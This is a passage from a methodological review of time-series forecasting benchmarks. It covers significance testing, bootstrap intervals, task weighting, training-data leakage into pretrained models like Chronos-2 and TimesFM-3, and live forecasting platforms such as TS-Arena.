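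Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, objected that the significance tests on M3's results addressed the wrong claim. They compared a combination of methods with its best component, but a forecaster rarely knows in advance which component will be best. M3's combination of three methods had a 4.7% lower error than its typical component. In 30 earlier studies, the average reduction was 12.5%.

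Armstrong's objection is sound for a forecaster who has to choose before seeing the results, but the advice to ignore significance tests altogether goes too far for leaderboards, where a 1% gap may well be due to chance. Armstrong also recommends reporting the size of a difference with a confidence interval, which is more informative than "significant" or "not significant".

Many machine learning papers use the Nemenyi test, which treats two methods as different if their average ranks differ by more than a *critical difference*:

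$$\text{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6R}}$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of methods and is about 3.57 for 21 methods at the 5% level. A critical-difference diagram shows the methods along a line by average rank, with a bar joining any group whose average ranks do not differ significantly.

For the 21 methods and 100 tasks in the fev-bench paper, the critical difference is about 3.1 ranks. Chronos-2 leads TiRex by only 1.6 ranks, so this test would not find a significant difference between them. With M3's 24 methods and 3,003 series, the critical difference would be about 0.7 ranks.

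Shchur and colleagues avoid the test because it is often too cautious and doesn't measure the size of a difference. It is too cautious partly because its formula assumes that ranks vary as much as they would if every order of the 21 methods were equally likely. In practice, two strong models both rank near the top on most tasks, so the gap between their ranks varies much less.

### The paired bootstrap

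fev-bench instead estimates how much a result would change with a different selection of tasks. To compare two models, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks appear several times, and about 37 do not appear at all.
2. Keep both models' errors for every task drawn, so that the comparison stays paired.
3. Calculate the share of these tasks that one model wins, and its average reduction in error relative to the other.
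4. Repeat this 1,000 times.
5. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest form a 95% confidence interval.

The lead is significant if the interval for the share of wins lies entirely above 50% or the interval for the error reduction lies entirely above zero.

Pairing matters because some tasks are hard for every model. Suppose one model's error is exactly 2% lower than another's on every task, while both models' ratios to the baseline range from 0.2 to 1.5. Separate intervals for the two skill scores would overlap almost completely, but the paired interval would contain only the value 2%.

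Chronos-2's lead over every other model in the fev-bench paper was significant. The skill scores imply that its quantile loss was about 8% lower than TiRex's. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 did not differ significantly, since their losses were only 0.7% apart. TimesFM-2.5 had a slightly higher skill score than TiRex on MASE.

Unlike the Nemenyi test, these intervals do not adjust for the number of comparisons. The 21 methods form 210 pairs, so even if all the methods were equally good, about ten pairs would appear to differ significantly.

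Bootstrapping the ranks is less reliable. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) describes the simple version, which ranks all models in each resample and takes the middle 95% of each model's ranks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on language-model leaderboards, explains that the standard bootstrap breaks down when models are nearly tied. Chance puts one of two equally good models ahead in the observed results, and the resamples tend to repeat that lead. If the lead is one standard error, the lucky model comes first in about 84% of resamples instead of the correct 50%. To fix this, the paper proposes drawing far fewer tasks in each resample than the leaderboard contains.

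### When tasks share data

The bootstrap treats tasks as independent draws, but fev-bench's 100 tasks come from about 40 sources. Hourly, daily, weekly and monthly versions of the same Texas electricity data count as four tasks, and 15 tasks come from the BOOM collection of computer measurements. A model that does well on one task will probably do well on others from the same source, so the intervals are likely to be too narrow.

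Related tasks, like correlated series, provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If results from the same source had a correlation of 0.2 and results from different sources had none, the 100 tasks would be equivalent to about 56 independent ones, and the intervals should be about a third wider. With a correlation of 0.5 within each source, they would be equivalent to about 34, and the intervals should be about 70% wider.

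A better method is to resample whole sources, keeping each source's tasks together. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look for the causes of faults, does this with 13 test environments. The best and worst of its seven models remained clearly separate, but neighbours in the middle overlapped, so the results could be used to group models into bands but not to rank them exactly. The same could be done for fev-bench, since its developers publish the raw results. Chronos-2's 8% lead over TiRex is more likely to survive such a test than a lead of 1% or 2%.

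### How much the weights matter

A ranking also depends on how much each result counts. TIME's main leaderboard weights all tasks equally, while its analysis by pattern weights all variates equally. The table compares the average MASE ratios of seven models under the two schemes, with their ranks among all 12 models in brackets. The figures by variate are calculated from the scores for strong and weak trends, which each cover half of the variates.

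| Model | Equal weight per task | Equal weight per variate |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.662 (1) | 0.610 (1) |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.669 (2) | 0.627 (2) |
| TiRex | 0.683 (3) | 0.652 (4) |
| Toto | 0.698 (4) | 0.661 (5) |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.703 (5) | 0.650 (3) |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.733 (7) | 0.697 (8) |
| Sundial | 0.758 (9) | 0.679 (7) |

The top two keep their places, but Moirai 2.0 and Sundial each move up two places. Qiao and colleagues consider the right level of averaging an open question. For a general ranking, weighting tasks equally is better here because most of TIME's variates are cloud data.

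fev-bench's ranking barely changes when each of its seven fields gets the same total weight. Chronos-2's skill score falls from 47.3% to 45.3%, TiRex's from 42.6% to 41.7% and TimesFM-2.5's from 42.2% to 41.3%. Two close pairs change places: Toto moves ahead of TabPFN-TS, and the statistical ensemble moves ahead of CatBoost.

Giving each field equal weight in fev-bench is a milder test than averaging by variate in TIME. fev-bench has 26 energy tasks and five nature tasks, so each nature task then counts about five times as much as each energy task. In TIME, averaging by variate raises the share of three cloud tasks from 3% of the total to 71%. fev-bench's ranking is stable under moderate changes in the weights, but a user who cares about only one field could still find a different order.

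### The small gaps at the top

Meyer and colleagues compared recent pretrained models on all three archives in September 2026. On GIFT-Eval, TimesFM-3.0 had the lowest CRPS, at 0.456 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, followed by Granite-PatchTST-FM at 0.467. The next seven models scored between 0.474 and 0.485, a range of about 2.4%. The researchers' own model, t0-beta, came third, with a CRPS less than half a percent lower than that of the largest version of Toto-2.0, which came fourth.

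They also report how often their smaller model, t0-alpha, beat five higher-ranked models on GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks:

| Opponent | Tasks won by t0-alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 51% | 40–61% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 49% | 39–60% |
| TiRex-2 | 45% | 35–56% |
| Chronos-2 | 43% | 33–54% |
| Toto-2.0 | 33% | 24–42% |

Only the interval for Toto-2.0 excludes 50%. With about 100 tasks, a win rate must be roughly ten points away from 50% to be significant, and halving that margin would take four times as many tasks. GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from only 23 datasets, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

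When many similar models compete, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky, so it will usually score somewhat worse on new tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* calls this the winner's curse and uses resampling to estimate how much to subtract from the winning score.

TimesFM-3.0's first place on GIFT-Eval is more convincing because the model also led on fev-bench and TIME. Its leads there were small, with an error 2.7% lower than Chronos-2's on fev-bench and 0.6% lower than the largest Toto-2.0's on TIME. But luck is less likely to explain three first places than one, even though fev-bench shares some data with GIFT-Eval.

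The order of the models just behind it is much less certain. t0-beta ranked third on GIFT-Eval and fev-bench but fifth on TIME, while the largest Toto-2.0 ranked fourth, sixth and second by the same scores. A user has better reason to choose between these two by inputs and running cost than by rank, since t0-beta accepts covariates and has about a tenth as many parameters.

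## Test data seen in training, and forecasts scored live

Developers of pretrained models train on as much public data as they can find, and most test datasets are public. A model may therefore score well on a benchmark partly because it was trained on the test data.

### How leakage happens

The pedestrian counts for Melbourne in the Monash archive end on 30 April 2020, so a test on the final days falls in the city's first COVID-19 lockdown. A pretrained model could have an unfair advantage on this test for any of these reasons:

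- Its training data include the test values themselves, so it can partly reproduce them from memory.
- Its training data include earlier years of the same counts. It has then learned the weekly rhythm of these streets, though not the lockdown.
- Its training data include related series that run through April 2020, such as train journeys in the same city. Those series collapse in March and stay low, and the model can apply that pattern to pedestrians.

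In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) call the reuse of test datasets direct leakage and the transfer of information from related series indirect leakage. Indirect leakage is harder to prevent, because a developer can exclude every test dataset and still train on series that went through the same shock as the test series. A real forecaster at the end of March 2020 would not have had data on how those other series responded.

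A developer who trains a model on the earlier part of a series misleads readers by calling its result zero-shot, or by comparing it with the result of a model that never trained on that series.

If a model has trained on hourly electricity use, a test on daily totals of the same data uses sums of values the model has already seen. Meyer and colleagues argue that this is also leakage, but several model developers and fev-bench treat the two frequencies as practically independent.

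### An audit of 401 datasets

Meyer and colleagues at Paderborn University traced the datasets used to train and test 22 pretrained models published at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026. For each model, they recorded whether its developers had used a dataset only for training, split it by date into training and test data, or kept it only for testing. About 6% of the 401 datasets they found (roughly 24) had not been used to train or fine-tune any of the models, so only those could support a zero-shot comparison of all 22.

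Datasets in the other 94% can still be used to compare two models if neither has been trained on them, but fewer datasets qualify with each model added to the comparison. The Australian electricity demand data from the Monash archive, for example, was used to train Lag-Llama and Timer, split between training and testing for Moirai, and used as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM.

Overlaps are also hard to spot because people rename, rescale and aggregate datasets when they copy them. One set of Portuguese electricity readings is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Two collections contain data on 2015 car rides and cite the same source, but one has Uber's rides and the other Lyft's. Chronos was trained on solar power data from every American state at five-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval tests models on solar power data from Alabama at intervals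 from ten minutes to a week. The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the connection and left the solar data out of their training as a precaution.

### How much overlap changes the error

GIFT-Eval compared the original Moirai model, whose training data contained 0.1% of GIFT-Eval's test data, with a version trained without any overlap. According to Meyer and colleagues, the original's mean absolute percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points on short horizons, 15 on medium and 29 on long. The gap also grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest to 34 for the largest, which would fit the idea that larger models memorise more.

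These averages cover only four combinations of dataset and frequency, and several identical scores appear under two different datasets, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out either dataset still gives the same pattern, with gaps of 7 to 9, 11 to 17 and 23 to 30 points. A more serious problem is that the two versions had different training data overall, so some of the gap may come from that difference instead of the leak.

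Accidental leaks in published benchmarks support the same conclusion. In one Spanish energy test, Chronos had an sMAPE of 4.9%, against 8.1% for the best model that was not pretrained. But Chronos's training set included the Spanish data, so nobody knows how well it would have done without them.

Meyer and colleagues illustrate indirect leakage with an experiment by Joaquín Amat Rodrigo and Javier Escobar Ortiz on passenger numbers in Madrid. A model forecast metro journeys after training on data from buses, roads and trains, but none from the metro. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the training data stopped at the start of the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when the data continued through the test period. This is close to the worst case, because nearly all the training series were closely related to the metro.

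Meyer and colleagues then tested whether the effect holds for a more mixed collection. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, mostly cash withdrawals and tourism figures, along with seven stock indices from countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil. They trained one version on index data ending in December 2019 and another on index data continuing through 2020. Both versions then forecast 2020 values of the American S&P 500, an index neither had trained on. They repeated the experiment with ten random starting points.

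| Period of the forecast | Mean absolute error, indices to 2019 | Mean absolute error, indices to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 May 2020, including the crash | 217 | 190 |
| Rest of the period | 108.3 | 108.7 |

The version that had seen the crash elsewhere did 12% better on average during the crash and no better afterwards, which is the pattern expected from indirect leakage. The evidence is modest, because two of the ten runs account for more than half of the gain, and all ten concern the same crash and index. Meyer and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models are probably more vulnerable, since they can memorise more. But related series may also make up a smaller share of a much larger training set, and the researchers acknowledge that the size of the effect in real models is largely unknown.

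### What the archives do about it

GIFT-Eval's training corpus prevents direct leakage only if developers train on nothing else. Google, for example, trained TimesFM-3 on this corpus together with Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series. GIFT-Eval's leaderboard flags models with possible leakage but does not show what they would have scored without it. The corpus also excludes whole datasets, not periods of time, so indirect leakage remains possible.

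TIME's fresh datasets help only until developers train on them, and nothing prevents that once the data are public. Its test periods are also in the past, so a model may have been trained on related series from the same months. Screening each variate does not address either problem.

fev-bench asks developers to report which tasks overlap with their training data, and replaces the model's scores on those tasks with Chronos-Bolt's. Suppose a model's true error is 0.55 times the seasonal naive forecast's on every task, a skill score of 45%. If it has trained on ten of the 100 tasks and the developer says so, Chronos-Bolt's scores of about 0.61 bring the skill score down to 44.4%. If the developer says nothing and the leak halves the error on those ten tasks, the skill score rises to 48.7%. That is a large reward for silence, or for an honest mistake, on a leaderboard where TiRex and TimesFM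 2.5 are 0.4 points apart. A model weaker than Chronos-Bolt, on the other hand, gains from declaring an overlap.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes another remedy, regularly refreshing a benchmark with altered copies of its own series. A model cannot have memorised the exact new values, but the copies keep much of the original series, so a model trained on the original may still have an advantage.

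Meyer and colleagues conclude that developers should be free to train on any data, and that benchmark organizers should be responsible for keeping test data separate from it. Every test value would have to be later than the last value used to train any model in the comparison. This would prevent both direct and indirect leakage, but it would also exclude nearly every dataset in the existing archives.

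### TimesFM-3 on artificial series

Researchers can also generate series that did not exist when the model was trained. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) did this for TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. They fixed their processes, methods, error measures and hypotheses on 8 September, before making any forecasts.

They generated series from nine processes. Six were standard statistical processes for which ARIMA or exponential smoothing is the right kind of model, at least for the average. The other three produced a sudden jump, growth that levels off, and intermittent demand. They generated 200 series for each of the 36 combinations of process and length (24, 48, 96 or 200 values), 7,200 in total, and forecast the next 12 values of each.

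TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 combinations, automatic ARIMA in ten and other classical methods in the other ten. The table shows each method's error as a multiple of the lowest error in the same combination. The last column leaves out the seasonal series with only 24 values (two yearly cycles).

| Method | Median | Worst | Worst without two-cycle series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
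| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was thus rarely far from the best. Four other pretrained models, including Chronos-2 and TiRex, had worst cases between 2.18 and 3.06, so pretraining alone does not ensure this robustness. However, the researchers added the worst-case comparison after seeing the results, and it depends on how well the best competitor does. In a version with varied parameters where the classical methods had to detect the season themselves, automatic ARIMA's worst case was 1.58 and TimesFM-3's was 1.55. ARIMA compared better there without having improved, because the seasonal naive forecast, previously the best competitor on short seasonal series, did badly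 once it was no longer given the season.

Automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing did worst on short seasonal series. On 24 values from an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The program ignored the season because the 24 values covered only two cycles, too few for it to select a seasonal model. With at least four cycles of seasonal ARIMA data, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

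TimesFM-3 also had weaknesses. Its low MASE on intermittent demand came from forecasts close to zero, and always forecasting zero scored even better. When growth had already levelled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th step, although the series stayed flat.

### TimesFM-3 against the M4 entries

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 of M4's monthly series, each with at least 120 past values, and compared it with the original entries using M4's overall weighted average (OWA).

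| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 0.831 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash (fourth) | 0.841 |
| Smyl's hybrid (first) | 0.848 |
| Pawlikowski and colleagues (third) | 0.849 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta | 0.926 |

Four M4 entries from 2018 beat every pretrained model tested. Leakage cannot explain this, because any leaked M4 data would have helped the pretrained models. The margins are small, though, and the M4 entries had the advantage of being built for this competition. A rank test found no significant difference between the best entry and TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 or TiRex.

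When the researchers gave each method only the last 24 values, the pretrained models did better. TimesFM-3's MASE was 1.05 and automatic ARIMA's was 1.18. This agrees with the results on short artificial series.

A final test used 101 monthly series on the American economy. Every method forecast January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The difference was not statistically significant, and TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement too far on a few series, which raised its average.

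Artificial data avoid the problem of memorised values but have other limitations. TimesFM-3 was trained partly on artificial series, which may have included the types of process used in the test. The nine processes also leave out much of what real series contain. Judged on four features, including trend and seasonal strength, the original artificial series resembled only 48.5% of the M4 sample, and a version with varied parameters resembled 75.8%. The researchers also used the ten artificial series most similar to each M4 series to predict TimesFM-3's performance relative to ARIMA, but the correlation with the actual results was only 0.06. The experiment is therefore useful for finding particular weaknesses, but a poor guide to which method will forecast a given real series best.

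### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

Testing a model on data recorded late enough after its release, as with the economic series, rules out memorised test values. But the researchers already have the outcomes when they run the test, and could choose the dataset or settings that give the result they prefer. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines for 96-hour carbon-intensity* (2026) distinguishes such tests from live forecasts in its own work on the carbon emissions from Nordic electricity. Its main test uses hours after the models' release but is not live. A separate log contains forecasts that a program issues each day while most of the 96 hours are still in the future.

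In a live evaluation, participants must submit forecasts before the outcomes occur. The M6 competition ran this way for a year, and three newer platforms are meant to do so continuously.

| | TS-Arena | Impermanent | LiveHouse-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Electricity prices, demand and generation | Activity on 400 GitHub projects | 17 datasets, from river flow to Bitcoin |
| Frequencies | 15 minutes, hourly | Hourly to monthly | One second to yearly |
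| New forecasts | One round a day for each of 14 challenges | Each time the previous horizon ends | As new data arrive |
| First published results | 2025, calculated afterwards | Up to 12 February 2026 | Ten datasets, June 2026 |

### TS-Arena

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform from the same group at Paderborn. The platform uses 186 series from the German electricity market site SMARD, the Finnish grid operator Fingrid, and Gridstatus, which covers American grids including those of New York and California. At a fixed time each day, participants receive the last 1,000 values of each series in a challenge. They then have 14 minutes to forecast the next day of 15-minute data, or 59 minutes to forecast the next three days of hourly data. The platform rejects late forecasts and calculates MASE once the outcomes are known. It also records what data were available at each moment, because grid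 operators sometimes correct their figures.

The team produced the published 2025 results afterwards rather than live, by running the models on about 5,000 rounds and entering each model only from its release date. Chronos-2 had the highest Elo rating, followed by TiRex, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5. The Elo ratings compare two models only on rounds that both entered, but the average MASE scores are not limited to shared rounds. TiRex's lower average (0.682 against 0.732 for Chronos-2) may therefore reflect easier months, since TiRex entered in May and Chronos-2 in October.

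Chronos-Bolt and the seasonal naive forecast both covered almost the whole year, so their averages are comparable. Chronos-Bolt's MASE was 26% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, close to its skill score of 26.5% on fev-bench. The two results use different data and averaging methods, but their similarity is some evidence that the fev-bench score was not mostly due to leakage.

*TS-Arena* gives confidence intervals of roughly 90 points either side of each rating, and those of the leading models overlap. The intervals come from replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. The intervals do not measure how much the ratings would change with other days or other series. The results are somewhat favourable to the models because the team left out electricity from coal and gas, which often stays at zero for long periods and then jumps.

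### Impermanent

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) uses the 400 GitHub projects with the most stars. It counts new issues, proposed code changes, code uploads and new stars, and updates the data daily. These counts change abruptly when a project releases a new version or attracts sudden attention.

In the first results, the four pretrained models had better average ranks than all the statistical methods, and TimesFM 2.5 did best on most measures. Its median MASE was 0.61 times that of a forecast of zero. The same ratio was 1.27 for the seasonal naive forecast and 3.16 for automatic ARIMA, so both did worse than forecasting no activity, probably because many of the series are mostly zeros. On CRPS, even TimesFM 2.5 had a ratio of 1.06, slightly worse than the zero forecast. The results cover only about five weeks of daily forecasts and a few days of hourly ones, so they are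 weak evidence of how well the models handle change over time.

### LiveHouse-TS

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 fields, but most of its datasets contain one place or one asset. Examples are the temperature in Shanghai, the flow of the Potomac River and daily visits to the Wikipedia article "Time series". The platform scores a model only on outcomes that appear after the model joins. It also checks when each input value became public, since a measurement for Monday may not be published until Wednesday.

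Wen and colleagues report that Chronos-2 leads GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME among the models they compare, but falls well behind Moirai 2.0 and Toto on CRPS in the live benchmark LiveHouse-TS. They conclude that static benchmarks don't measure how well models cope with changing data.

| Model | Average rank, RMSE | Average rank, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | **3.30** | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
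| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | **2.30** |
| Toto | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |

The scores do not support such a broad conclusion. On RMSE, the models that lead the static benchmarks lead here too. The reversal appears only on CRPS, where TimesFM 2.5 ranks below ARIMA despite having the best point forecasts. One possible cause is that the platform may have lost some models' quantiles when converting their output to a common format, which would worsen their CRPS but leave their RMSE unchanged. Wen and colleagues also publish weekly CRPS rankings for July, in which first place alternates among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS. Three of these four are near the bottom of the pretrained models in the overall CRPS ranking. Until someone explains why the weekly and overall rankings disagree, the TS-Arena results are better evidence, and they largely agree with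 the static benchmarks.

### The costs of live testing

Live tests are slow when the horizon is long. An 18-month forecast made in December 2026 cannot be fully scored until mid-2028, and the model that made it may be replaced before then. Google replaced TimesFM 2.5 with TimesFM-3 in less than a year. Live platforms therefore mostly test forecasts for the next few hours or days, though LiveHouse-TS includes China's yearly economic output with a horizon of five years.

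Few fields have free, continuous and reliable data feeds. Grid operators publish demand within minutes, but hospitals and retailers rarely publish anything comparable, so live platforms cannot yet replace tests on data such as M5's. Wen and colleagues had to leave seven of their 17 datasets out of the results because the feeds sometimes had missing values. TS-Arena's feeds include no covariates, so it cannot fairly test models that use weather forecasts.

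Nobody can rerun a live test on the same terms, either. A model released in June cannot enter January's rounds, and comparing it with older models only on shared rounds leaves little data at first. *TS-Arena* partly solves this with a public archive of past rounds, which its team updates every quarter. Anyone can test a new model on the archived rounds immediately, provided all the model's training data are older than those rounds. But readers again have to trust what the developer says about the training data.
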